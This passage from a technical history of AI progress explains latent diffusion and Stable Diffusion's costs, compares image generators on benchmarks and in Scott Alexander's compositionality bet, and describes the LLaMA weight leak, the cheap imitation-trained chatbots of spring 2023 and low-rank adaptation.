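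Rombach and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. First, they train an *autoencoder*, which has two parts. An encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the *latent*, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Second, they keep the autoencoder unchanged and train a diffusion model on the latents instead of the pixels, using the same training objective. Third, to generate an image, the diffusion model turns random noise into a clean latent, and the decoder converts this into pixels in a single pass.

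In Stable Diffusion the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position. The latent of a 512-pixel picture therefore has

$$64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384 \text{ values},$$

which is 48 times fewer. The caption enters through a text encoder, and at every round the network can draw on the encoded words for each part of the picture.

The saving in computing time is smaller than 48-fold. In a test of filling in missing parts of pictures, which used milder compression, Rombach and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 2.7 times over diffusion on pixels, with a better FID. Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of between 4 and 16 worked best. A factor of 2 left training slow, and a factor of 32 threw away detail that the decoder could not restore. After the same number of training steps, a latent model with a factor of 8 had an FID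 38 points better than the pixel model's.

### The open ingredients

Stable Diffusion's developers had three ingredients to work with that anyone could get.

The first was the method, which Rombach and colleagues had published in December 2021 along with their code and trained models. The second was data. They trained on the English part of LAION-5B, a successor to the LAION dataset that Google had used. This part contains about two billion captioned images, though the captions were often poor. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on roughly 650 million pairs, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, so the public dataset was about three times as large as the private one.

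The third ingredient, CLIP, came from OpenAI. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the Munich research group CompVis, states that the model uses one of OpenAI's CLIP text encoders and keeps it fixed, "as suggested in the Imagen paper". Both closed developers had therefore helped their open rival. OpenAI supplied a finished component, and Google supplied advice on how to use one. Cottier described the same kind of diffusion cascade for GPT-3, but in this case the cascade supplied more of the final product.

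The last two requirements were computing power and a willingness to publish. CompVis trained the model on 256 A100 chips for 150,000 chip-hours, less than a fifth of what Meta needed for OPT-175B. That was few enough for a start-up to take part, and Stability AI did. The developers released the weights under a licence that restricts harmful uses but otherwise lets people use and modify them.

The Stable Diffusion team knew about the problems that had stopped Google from releasing its model. They warned in the model card that LAION-5B, the training dataset, contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safety measures. They also wrote that the model can't produce legible text and does badly on requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere, the kind of composition at issue in a public bet on image generators. Google had used similar data and seen similar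 risks, but the Stable Diffusion team chose to release its model anyway. After GPT-3 came out, almost two years had passed before a developer was willing to give away a copy.

### What training cost, and why it fell

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, is the source of two figures for the cost of training Stable Diffusion. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports his estimate of the market price. Clark (2023), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 328*, cites him for about $300,000. The two figures may describe the same run at different prices. Over 150,000 chip-hours, $600,000 comes to $4 an hour and $300,000 to $2. Given Google Cloud's prices at the time, $2 is closer to what a large customer would have paid.

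MosaicML, a start-up that sold training services, then worked on making the training cheaper.

| | A100-hours | Dollars per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1, higher account | 150,000 | 4.00 | $600,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1, lower account | 150,000 | 2.00 | $300,000 |
| MosaicML, first estimate | 78,735 | 2.03 | $160,000 |
| MosaicML, actual run, spring 2023 | about 24,000 | about 2 | $47,700 |
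| MosaicML, estimate without interruptions | 21,000 | 2.00 | $42,000 |

The hours for the first estimate come from MosaicML's *diffusion benchmark*, and the last row comes from *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* by Patel, Yuen and colleagues. The hours for the actual run are its cost divided by MosaicML's usual hourly price.

Starting from the higher account, the cost fell by a factor of 14, which divides into fewer hours and cheaper hours:

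$$\frac{600{,}000}{42{,}000} \approx \frac{150{,}000}{21{,}000} \times \frac{4}{2} \approx 7.1 \times 2.$$

If the lower account is right, the price per chip-hour hardly changed, and the roughly sevenfold fall in cost came entirely from needing fewer hours. Either way, most of the fall came from better use of the same chip. With GPT-3, by contrast, a large part of the saving came from a new generation of chips.

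The workloads are similar enough to compare. MosaicML copied Stable Diffusion 2, whose training uses 2.8 billion images, counting repeats. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 1.17 million steps of 2,048 images each, or about 2.4 billion images, but a larger share of these were at the higher resolution. Patel and colleagues themselves claim an eightfold saving, probably relative to a higher figure for version 2. Anyscale's *Scalable and Cost Efficient Stable Diffusion Pre Training with Ray* gives a baseline of more than 200,000 hours.

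Patel and colleagues computed the outputs of the image and text encoders once and stored them, because both encoders stay fixed during training and give the same output each time the program returns to an image. They also fixed a bug that wasted memory, used less precise arithmetic in some layers, and split the parameter updates among the chips. They calculated the running average of Stable Diffusion's parameters only for the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps, because earlier steps hardly affect the result. On 128 chips, these changes cut training from 62,987 to 21,000 chip-hours, a factor of three.

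Some of the difference between the $160,000 and the later figures came from the number of chips, since training faster on more chips costs more. The first estimate assumed 256 chips running for 13 days. MosaicML calculated that eight chips would have done the same work for $99,000, because they lose less time exchanging data, but would have taken 259 days.

None of these figures covers the full cost of building an image generator. They leave out salaries, failed experiments, and the training of CLIP and the autoencoder. MosaicML used pretrained versions of both, though it described its model as trained from scratch. These omissions affect comparisons with DALL-E 2. Mostaque guessed that OpenAI had used about a million A100-hours, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion, but he included CLIP and the models that enlarge the images. He was also a competitor, and OpenAI published no figure.

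Costs kept falling after 2023. *Stretching Each Dollar*, by Sehwag and colleagues, describes a 1.16-billion-parameter model that cost $1,890 to train and reached an FID of 12.7, almost exactly the same as latent diffusion in 2021. Some of its training images were synthetic, so it also benefited from earlier generators.

### How close Stable Diffusion came

Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues, most of them university researchers, compared DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion in *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022). They asked twenty graduate students to rate images from both models on three tasks, each with ten easy, ten medium and ten hard prompts. The students gave 3,600 ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to percentages.

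| Task | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 65.7 | 54.4 |
| Faces | 81.7 | 70.2 |
| Shapes | 56.8 | 57.6 |

The counting result is fairly reliable despite the small number of prompts, since DALL-E 2 scored higher on 24 of the 30. It led by 17 points with one to three objects and by 18 points with more than ten, but the two models were level at just over 50 percent with four to ten. They were also equal on shapes overall, where neither did well. The test therefore showed a moderate gap a few months after Stable Diffusion's release, mainly in counting and faces.

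A much larger comparison, *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), introduced the HEIM benchmark and tested 26 models available as of July 2023. It used 62 sets of prompts and both automatic scores and human ratings, with at least five people rating each image. Most of the team was from Stanford University. A few members worked for companies whose models were tested, but none worked for OpenAI or Stability AI.

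HEIM summarises the results as win rates. A model's win rate on a given measure is the probability that it beats another model picked at random.

| Model | Matching the prompt | Reasoning | Photorealism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Openjourney v1 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
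| DeepFloyd-IF XL | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Fifteen months after its announcement, DALL-E 2 still led on matching the prompt in general and on reasoning, the hardest part of prompt following, which here means getting objects, numbers and spatial relations right. Several open models had caught up on aesthetics, including Dreamlike Photoreal and Openjourney, two fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. Dreamlike Photoreal's developer used high-resolution photographs, while Openjourney's used images generated by Midjourney, a popular closed generator. Fine-tuning a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called *imitation training*. It made Openjourney's pictures attractive but did little to improve its reasoning, on which it ranked well below the original Stable Diffusion.

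Win rates reflect only how the models rank, so a tiny difference in score can look large. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, for example, have the same architecture, but their win rates on aesthetics are 0.67 and 0.20. DALL-E 2 led in reasoning, but its score on a test of placing and counting objects was only 47.2 percent, the best of any model. HEIM left out Imagen and Midjourney, which the researchers could not test in the same way, and SDXL, which had just been released.

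### SDXL against Midjourney

SDXL was Stability AI's attempt to match the closed generators of 2023. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) made the main network three times larger, with 2.6 billion parameters, and added a second, larger text encoder. Earlier versions had discarded small training pictures, because enlarging them taught the model to produce blurred images. Doing the same for SDXL would have lost 39 percent of the data. The team instead gave the network each picture's original size as an extra input, so it could learn from the small pictures and still produce sharp ones on request.

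SDXL was a large improvement over its predecessors. When people chose among four models, they picked one of the two versions of SDXL 85 percent of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 the other 15 percent. Yet SDXL had a worse FID than either older model. FID had been used to rank the models of 2022, but by mid-2023 it was useless for that purpose.

Podell and colleagues compared SDXL with Midjourney v5.1 using five prompts from each category of PartiPrompts, a public collection from Google. Paid raters made 17,153 comparisons and preferred SDXL in 54.9 percent of them. Stability AI ran the test on its own model, which weakens the result as evidence. The raters voted on how well the image followed the prompt, so the result is no evidence that SDXL's pictures looked better. The result is also less precise than one would expect from so many votes, because they all concerned a small set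 of prompts.

OpenAI's tests three months later gave a different order, with Midjourney 5.2 rated 85 points above SDXL for prompt following. That gap corresponds to winning about 62 percent of comparisons. OpenAI had little interest in which of its two rivals came second, though it did have an interest in how its own model performed. But it used much longer captions than Stability AI had, and a newer version of Midjourney. Based on both sets of tests, SDXL and Midjourney were fairly close on short prompts, and Midjourney was ahead on long ones.

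### DALL-E 3 and the rewritten captions

OpenAI made its next advance in prompt following by changing the training captions. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the DALL-E 3 paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues, argues that image generators ignore parts of a request because the captions they are trained on are poor. People who put pictures on the web rarely describe the background, the positions of objects or how many there are. Sometimes the text has little to do with the picture. One image of a quilt and an iron came with the words "is he finished...just about!" A model trained on such pairs may not learn to follow every word of a prompt.

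Betker and colleagues' solution was to build a captioner, a language model that receives the CLIP numbers of an image and writes a new caption for it. At first it tended to leave out details, so they fine-tuned it on a small set of long descriptions that covered the surroundings, colours, style and any visible text. They then ran it on every image in the training set.

To test the idea, they trained identical generators on the same images with different captions. The first used only the original captions, the second used short synthetic captions for 95 percent of the images, and the third used long synthetic captions for the same share. They kept human captions for the remaining 5 percent to prevent the models from picking up the captioner's quirks, such as always beginning in the same way. They used CLIP to measure how well the images matched their captions. Both models trained on synthetic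 captions did slightly better than the first on ordinary captions and much better on long ones. In a further test, higher shares of synthetic captions always gave better results.

DALL-E 3 learned from long captions, so it works best with long requests, but most people write short ones. GPT-4 therefore expands the user's request into a detailed description before DALL-E 3 draws it. This also helps with some requests that the image generator would otherwise handle poorly, such as those involving an unusual relation between two objects.

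OpenAI compared the result with other generators by showing human raters two images side by side. The resulting Elo scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 5.2 | SDXL | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt following, 170 long captions | 153.3 | −104.8 | −189.5 | not tested |
| Style, same captions | 74.0 | 30.9 | −95.7 | not tested |
| Coherence, 250 COCO captions | 71.0 | 48.9 | −84.2 | not tested |
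| DrawBench | 61.7 | not tested | −34.0 | −79.3 |

By the usual Elo formula, DALL-E 3 would win about 82 percent of comparisons with Midjourney on prompt following, but only 56 percent on style. Against SDXL, an open-weight model, it would win about 88 percent on prompt following and 73 percent on style. In Elo points, SDXL trailed by twice as much on prompt following as on style.

OpenAI ran all of these tests, and the first suited DALL-E 3 especially well. Betker and colleagues chose the 170 captions, expanded them with GPT-4 and asked raters to judge the images against the expanded text, the kind of caption DALL-E 3 had learned from. On Google's DrawBench, DALL-E 3's lead over SDXL shrank from 343 points to 96, which is still equivalent to winning about 63 percent of comparisons. An automatic test with the original short prompts also put DALL-E 3 well ahead, with 70.4 percent correct against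 46.9 percent for SDXL, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, was no better than chance at checking the number of objects. DALL-E 3's lead in prompt following therefore seems real, but the 343-point figure overstates it.

Better captions helped in the experiment with identical models, but they may not account for all of DALL-E 3's lead. Betker and colleagues note that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements over DALL-E 2, which they did not describe or test separately. Still, DALL-E 3's remaining faults suggest that the captions were important. It was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", and so was the captioner. It also got plant and bird species wrong, which the captioner often made up.

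In the same tests, human raters preferred SDXL to DALL-E 2 by 45 Elo points on DrawBench. The automatic tests were mixed, with DALL-E 2 slightly ahead on DrawBench and SDXL ahead on matching colours and shapes to objects. OpenAI had no reason to favour SDXL, so it is fair to count the two as level. HEIM had found DALL-E 2 ahead of all the open models it tested, and SDXL came out in July 2023, so open models took about 15 months to catch up in prompt following. Stable Diffusion had come close in photorealism after four months. DALL-E 3 appeared only three months after the open models drew level.

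OpenAI withheld most details of DALL-E 3's training but published the captioning method, so followers at least knew what to try. OpenAI had also learned from its followers. DALL-E 3 is a latent diffusion model that uses the image encoder from Stable Diffusion, which Rombach and colleagues had trained and released. OpenAI built a new decoder to improve small details such as faces and text.

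## A bet on image generators and what one year of progress changed

In spring 2023 an Instagram account posted two pictures that Midjourney had made from the prompt "Donald Trump and Barack Obama playing basketball", one in March 2022 and the other in March 2023. In *Mind-blowing image reveals how AI art has progressed in 1 year*, an article for the design magazine Creative Bloq, John (2023) calls the earlier one a "nightmarish blob" and the later one practically photorealistic. One Instagram user wrote "Insane progress", and another thought the law would have to require watermarks on AI images.

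The pair shows that Midjourney had become much better at drawing famous people, but little else. Whoever posted it chose the prompt and the pictures, and the article gives no count of how many attempts each picture took. Nobody scored the pictures against the request. The request was also easy. It names two men whose faces are common online and one activity with an obvious arrangement, so a model that ignored word order would still get it right.

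A public bet on image generators left a better record, because the two bettors fixed the prompts and the pass mark in advance.

### The terms of the bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2 in 2022. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems, and that they would disappear after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought this naive, arguing that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving such problems was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general artificial intelligence.

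They bet 100 dollars on it in June 2022. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the full terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator of the day, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, would settle disagreements. Robots could replace people in the images because some generators refused to draw people.

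One of the prompts was "A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". DALL-E 2 drew astronauts, foxes and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut, and in one picture it merged the astronaut with the fox. It lacked *compositionality*, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and the way they are combined. A reader needs the order of the words, as well as the words themselves, to know who holds whom and who wears the lipstick. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words" model, which registers the words of a sentence without their structure. Such a model defaults to the usual arrangement, in which people wear the lipstick.

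The other four prompts also asked for unusual combinations: a raven with a key in its mouth, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral. Each also specified a setting and a style, such as oil painting or pixel art.

### The scorings, 2022–2025

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in June 2022. Three months later, Alexander (2022) declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, after a Google employee ran the prompts on Imagen and Parti, two unreleased Google generators. Alexander gave Imagen three passes, Parti two and Stable Diffusion none. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 both scored zero, so the bet did not distinguish between them. Imagen was a month older than the bet, so Alexander reasoned that AI had probably reached this level before he made the bet.

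Many of Alexander's commenters disagreed with his scoring, and Surge AI showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, because some did not see the globe near its tail as a bell. None accepted the robot with the basketball as a farmer, though Alexander had been lenient about its small hat. Only one picture had clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

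Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a factory or a cathedral, and some mistook the key for a cane or an umbrella. Alexander had known what to look for, which probably made him judge the pictures generously. But guessing the prompt is a harder test than the bet required, because people describing a picture leave out things they can see.

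In a third test, twenty raters compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a less decisive result than Google had reported from its own set of prompts.

Chen (2024) reported the next scoring, by five Surge AI raters, on 8 January 2024 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat prompt, with nine correct pictures out of ten, and on the farmer prompt, with two out of ten. It produced no correct pictures for the other three prompts, though two of its fox pictures came close. Midjourney produced no correct pictures in 50 attempts, ten months after the basketball picture that had impressed Instagram users. Most of its fox pictures merged the fox and the astronaut, as DALL-E 2 had done in 2022. In *Open Thread 311*, Alexander relayed the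 verdict that the models were "not quite there".

By December 2024 Google's Imagen 3 may have been good enough to win the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives it four passes out of five from only four images per prompt, some of which Google's filter blocked. Alexander later looked at Imagen 3 pictures from the same month, which may well have been the same ones, and counted about three passes because he saw no lipstick on the fox. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

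On 1 June 2025 a reader generated the pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all five were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Gwern had already taken a side on the wider question, arguing in *Image Scaling Works* that known techniques could fix DALL-E 2's faults. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of such systems, also accepted the result.

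| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept. 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, Sept. 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 (Chen) | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Cat in top hat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama with bell | no | yes | split | no | yes | yes |
| Fox with lipstick | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
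| Farmer in cathedral | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Passes | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

By Surge AI's scoring, the best result rose from one pass to two in the sixteen months after September 2022. Most of the improvement came over the next year and a half.

### The forecast for the end of 2023

Forecasters had expected a faster win. On 22 December 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus opened 50 questions about the coming year, announced in *Announcing the ACX 2023 Prediction Contest!* (2022). One was whether an image model would win the bet during 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen of Surge AI, and the answer was no.

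The two published figures for this forecast, 62 percent and 90 percent, come from different sites. Alexander's 62 percent is a price on Manifold, a market where people trade with play money and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. He doesn't name the market, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who traded on it, gives the same number for Manifold in *2023 Prediction Evaluations*, written in early January 2024 while traders were waiting for Chen's verdict. The 90 percent comes from Metaculus, which combines people's forecasts without any trading. It was the combined forecast of 85 people when the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* closed on 31 December 2023.

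The Metaculus crowd had been less confident for much of the year. Its forecast earned a baseline score of −87.9, which is an average over the time the question was open. If $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer, the score at any moment is

$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p).$$

A constant forecast of $p = 0.27$, or a 73 percent chance of a win, would have earned −87.9. The 73 percent is close to Manifold's price in mid-February 2023, when Mowshowitz sold to someone offering 71 percent.

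By the end of December, DALL-E 3 had been out for almost three months, and anyone with access could try the prompts. Much of the remaining uncertainty was about how Chen would judge the images. In February, Mowshowitz had bet against a win because Chen's first ruling showed how strict he was, and advised, "Always know your judge." He also tried DALL-E 3 himself, generating two images per prompt. One prompt clearly passed, one could have gone either way, a third might have passed with more attempts, and two looked hopeless. His results from those ten images were close to Chen's eventual score of two, while Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a win at 90 percent.

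Metaculus and Manifold both had good general records. *Who Predicted 2023?* (Alexander, 2024) compared them with the roughly 3,300 people who entered Alexander's contest. Over all the questions, Metaculus placed in the 99.5th percentile and Manifold in the 89th. A single miss doesn't show that either was badly calibrated, because events with a 90 percent probability should fail to happen one time in ten. But it does show that a good general record is little protection against error when a question depends on how one person will judge a picture.

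Alexander was right, and Vitor wrong, about whether models would pass within three years. But Alexander's estimate of a "few months" was far too short, and so was the forecasters' estimate of one year. Chen had the timing about right. Although he ruled against Alexander twice, Surge AI's 2022 article predicted that future models would pass soon. In January 2024 he was still confident that someone would win the bet by 2025.

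### Ten tries and public prompts

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, objected that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. The effect of the extra tries is easy to calculate. If each picture is correct with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct picture in ten is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}.$$

With ten tries per prompt, a model that gets one picture in ten right would pass a given prompt 65 percent of the time. If all five prompts were equally hard for it, it would pass at least three of them, and win the bet, 77 percent of the time. With one try per prompt, its chance of winning would be under 1 percent. Parti's results show how much luck could matter. It produced a correct picture for a third prompt on the eleventh attempt, one more than the bet allowed.

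The objection is strong against Alexander's September 2022 claim and would have been strong against a narrow win for DALL-E 3. It has little force against GPT-4o, which didn't need the extra tries. Alexander came to think that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which got some pictures right by coincidence.

Marcus also complained that five prompts were too few, and that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. He preferred Winoground, a test with 1,600 items in which a model must match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. People scored about 90 percent, and none of the models tested did much better than chance. But Winoground tests matching, so it doesn't directly measure how well a generator draws. The bet was about whether any model could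 do the task, so Alexander was allowed to pick the best one. Five prompts are enough to settle a bet but too few to establish a general ability, and Alexander conceded that Marcus had a point about the sample.

The other weakness is that the prompts had been public for three years. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus explains that he stayed out of the bet because developers can train a model on any known set of prompts without giving it a general skill. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did so. Marcus instead cites GPT-4o's failures on new prompts. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and got errors in all four attempts.

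But that prompt was both new and harder than the bet's prompts, so either difference could explain the failures. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene that Marcus had made up, in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That request was about as hard as the bet's prompts. GPT-4o failed when Alexander asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a set headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, even though most of those elements came from the public prompts. These results suggest that the number of details mattered more than whether the prompt was public, but they are only a handful of pictures, chosen by people who were arguing a case.

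Marcus therefore has good reason to reject Alexander's statement that AI had mastered image compositionality, even though image generators had improved since DALL-E 2. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Forecasting from striking pictures

A striking picture shows that a model can do something at least once. To forecast whether it will pass a test or do a job, you also need to know how often it succeeds and on what kinds of request. Someone extrapolating from Midjourney's two basketball pictures in March 2023 would have had no reason to expect 50 failures out of 50 in January 2024. Striking failures misled people too. Vitor thought the half-human raven suggested that the model lacked a faculty, but three years later a model drew the scene correctly on its first attempt.

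Counts are much more useful to a forecaster than examples. In Chen's verdict of January 2024, DALL-E 3 was one prompt short, and two of its ten fox pictures had nearly passed, so the optimists' defeat was less clear than the verdict makes it seem. If DALL-E 3's real success rate on the fox was 5 percent, a new set of ten pictures would have won Alexander the bet about 40 percent of the time, provided the cat and the farmer passed again.

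## LLaMA's leaked weights and the cheap chatbots of spring 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no freely downloadable language model was clearly better than even GPT-3, then two and a half years old. That changed in March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA models. By mid-April, four groups had released chatbots that they or their admirers compared with ChatGPT or closely related models, and three of the four reported training costs of $300 or less.

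Most of those comparisons, which implied that the cheap chatbots were about four months behind ChatGPT, were wrong. The chatbots had learned to write like ChatGPT, but on tests of factual knowledge and programming they were hardly better than the models they started from.

### From the leak to Open Assistant

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta granted access case by case. The models were capable for their size because Meta had trained them on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens of public text, at least three times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3. *LLaMA* reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters.

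About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. The magazine Vice, quoted in Fortune (2023), called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta said it would continue its open research practices. The leak also ended the wait that Cottier had measured. About 33 months after GPT-3, anyone could download a better model, although Meta hadn't intended to release it to everyone.

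Hobbyists began by getting LLaMA to run on ordinary machines. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which shrinks the smallest model from about 13 gigabytes to 3.4. Willison recorded what followed in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March the model ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Two days later it ran on a phone.

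The chatbots came next.

| Date in 2023 | Chatbot | Developer | Starting model | Fine-tuning data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Alpaca | Stanford University | LLaMA-7B | 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model | under $500 for data, under $100 for training |
| 30 March | Vicuna | LMSYS, a group from several universities | LLaMA-13B | 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT | $300 |
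| 3 April | Koala | University of California, Berkeley | LLaMA-13B | freely available dialogues, many with ChatGPT | $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant | LAION and volunteers | Pythia-12B and LLaMA-30B | 161,443 messages by volunteers | none given |

The date of the LLaMA leak and the figures for Koala come from a timeline in a leaked Google memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in full in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The timeline is not fully reliable, since it dates Vicuna to 19 March, but LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), is dated 30 March, as is the memo's own link to it. Vicuna therefore followed Alpaca by 17 days rather than six. The memo's date for Open Assistant is right, since Stanley (2023), a contributor, announced the release on 15 April.

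University researchers could apply to Meta for access, so the teams behind Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala may not have needed the leak. Hobbyists did.

The low costs cover only the last step of training. Meta had already paid for pretraining LLaMA-13B, which LMSYS lists at 135,000 chip-hours. At the 2022 cloud prices used above for OPT-175B, this would have cost between $250,000 and $400,000, about a thousand times as much as Vicuna's fine-tuning.

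### How Stanford made Alpaca

Like the image generator Openjourney, Alpaca was made by imitation training, in this case on text from an OpenAI model. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps.

1. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project called self-instruct.
2. They gave some of these as examples to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, and had it write new instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 different pairs at about one cent each.
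3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the pairs, which took three hours on eight A100 chips.

In the third step, the training program shows the model an instruction $x$ and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded answer $y$ more probable. It does this one token at a time, raising the sum

$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The only goal is to resemble the recorded answer. If OpenAI's model made a mistake, the new model learns the mistake, and a polite opening phrase counts for as much as a date or a name.

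The method needs only text from the stronger model, so it works on closed models. Fine-tuning made LLaMA follow instructions readily, when before it had often failed to follow them at all. But Alpaca made up facts more often than the model it copied. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, so Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca. Vicuna's developers got their data without using OpenAI's service, by collecting conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. These were longer than Alpaca's single questions and answers, so the team raised the maximum length of a training example from 512 to 2,048 tokens. It also cut the cost of training from about $1,000 to $300 by renting spare cloud capacity that the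 provider could take back at any time.

Meta's licence was another obstacle. According to the model card, BAIR's *Koala*, the Berkeley team released only the differences between Koala's weights and LLaMA's, so the file was useless to anyone who did not already have LLaMA.

Open Assistant avoided both problems. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated its training conversations, so it was not an imitation model, although people usually discussed it with the others. One version started from Pythia, an open-weight model from EleutherAI.

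### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning normally changes every parameter of a model. This takes a lot of memory, because the usual training method also stores running statistics for each parameter it changes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) proposed *low-rank adaptation*, a method that needs less memory.

A language model consists largely of matrices, and each layer multiplies its input $x$ by some of them. Low-rank adaptation freezes such a matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, the product of two much smaller matrices $B$ and $A$. The layer's output becomes

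$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

In LLaMA-7B, many of the matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers each. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The number of values to train is

$$(4{,}096 \times 8) + (8 \times 4{,}096) = 65{,}536,$$

which is 256 times fewer. Correcting two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers means training about 4.2 million parameters out of 6.7 billion.

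The product $BA$ has the same size as $W$, so the two can be added. But its rank is 8, which means it can shift the layer's output in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a pretrained model to a new task requires few such directions. Low-rank adaptation did as well as full fine-tuning or better on most of their tests, which supported the guess.

At the start of training, $B$ contains only zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$ once, and the model runs as fast as the original. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that stores the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

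Soon after Alpaca's release, the programmer Eric Wang used low-rank adaptation to repeat the training within hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. People could also share the small correction files without sharing LLaMA itself. Alpaca's and Vicuna's original developers instead changed all the parameters, on eight A100 chips, and still spent only a few hundred dollars.

### "We have no moat"

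Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, wrote the leaked memo for his colleagues. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad, who write for SemiAnalysis, published the text on 4 May 2023 without naming him.

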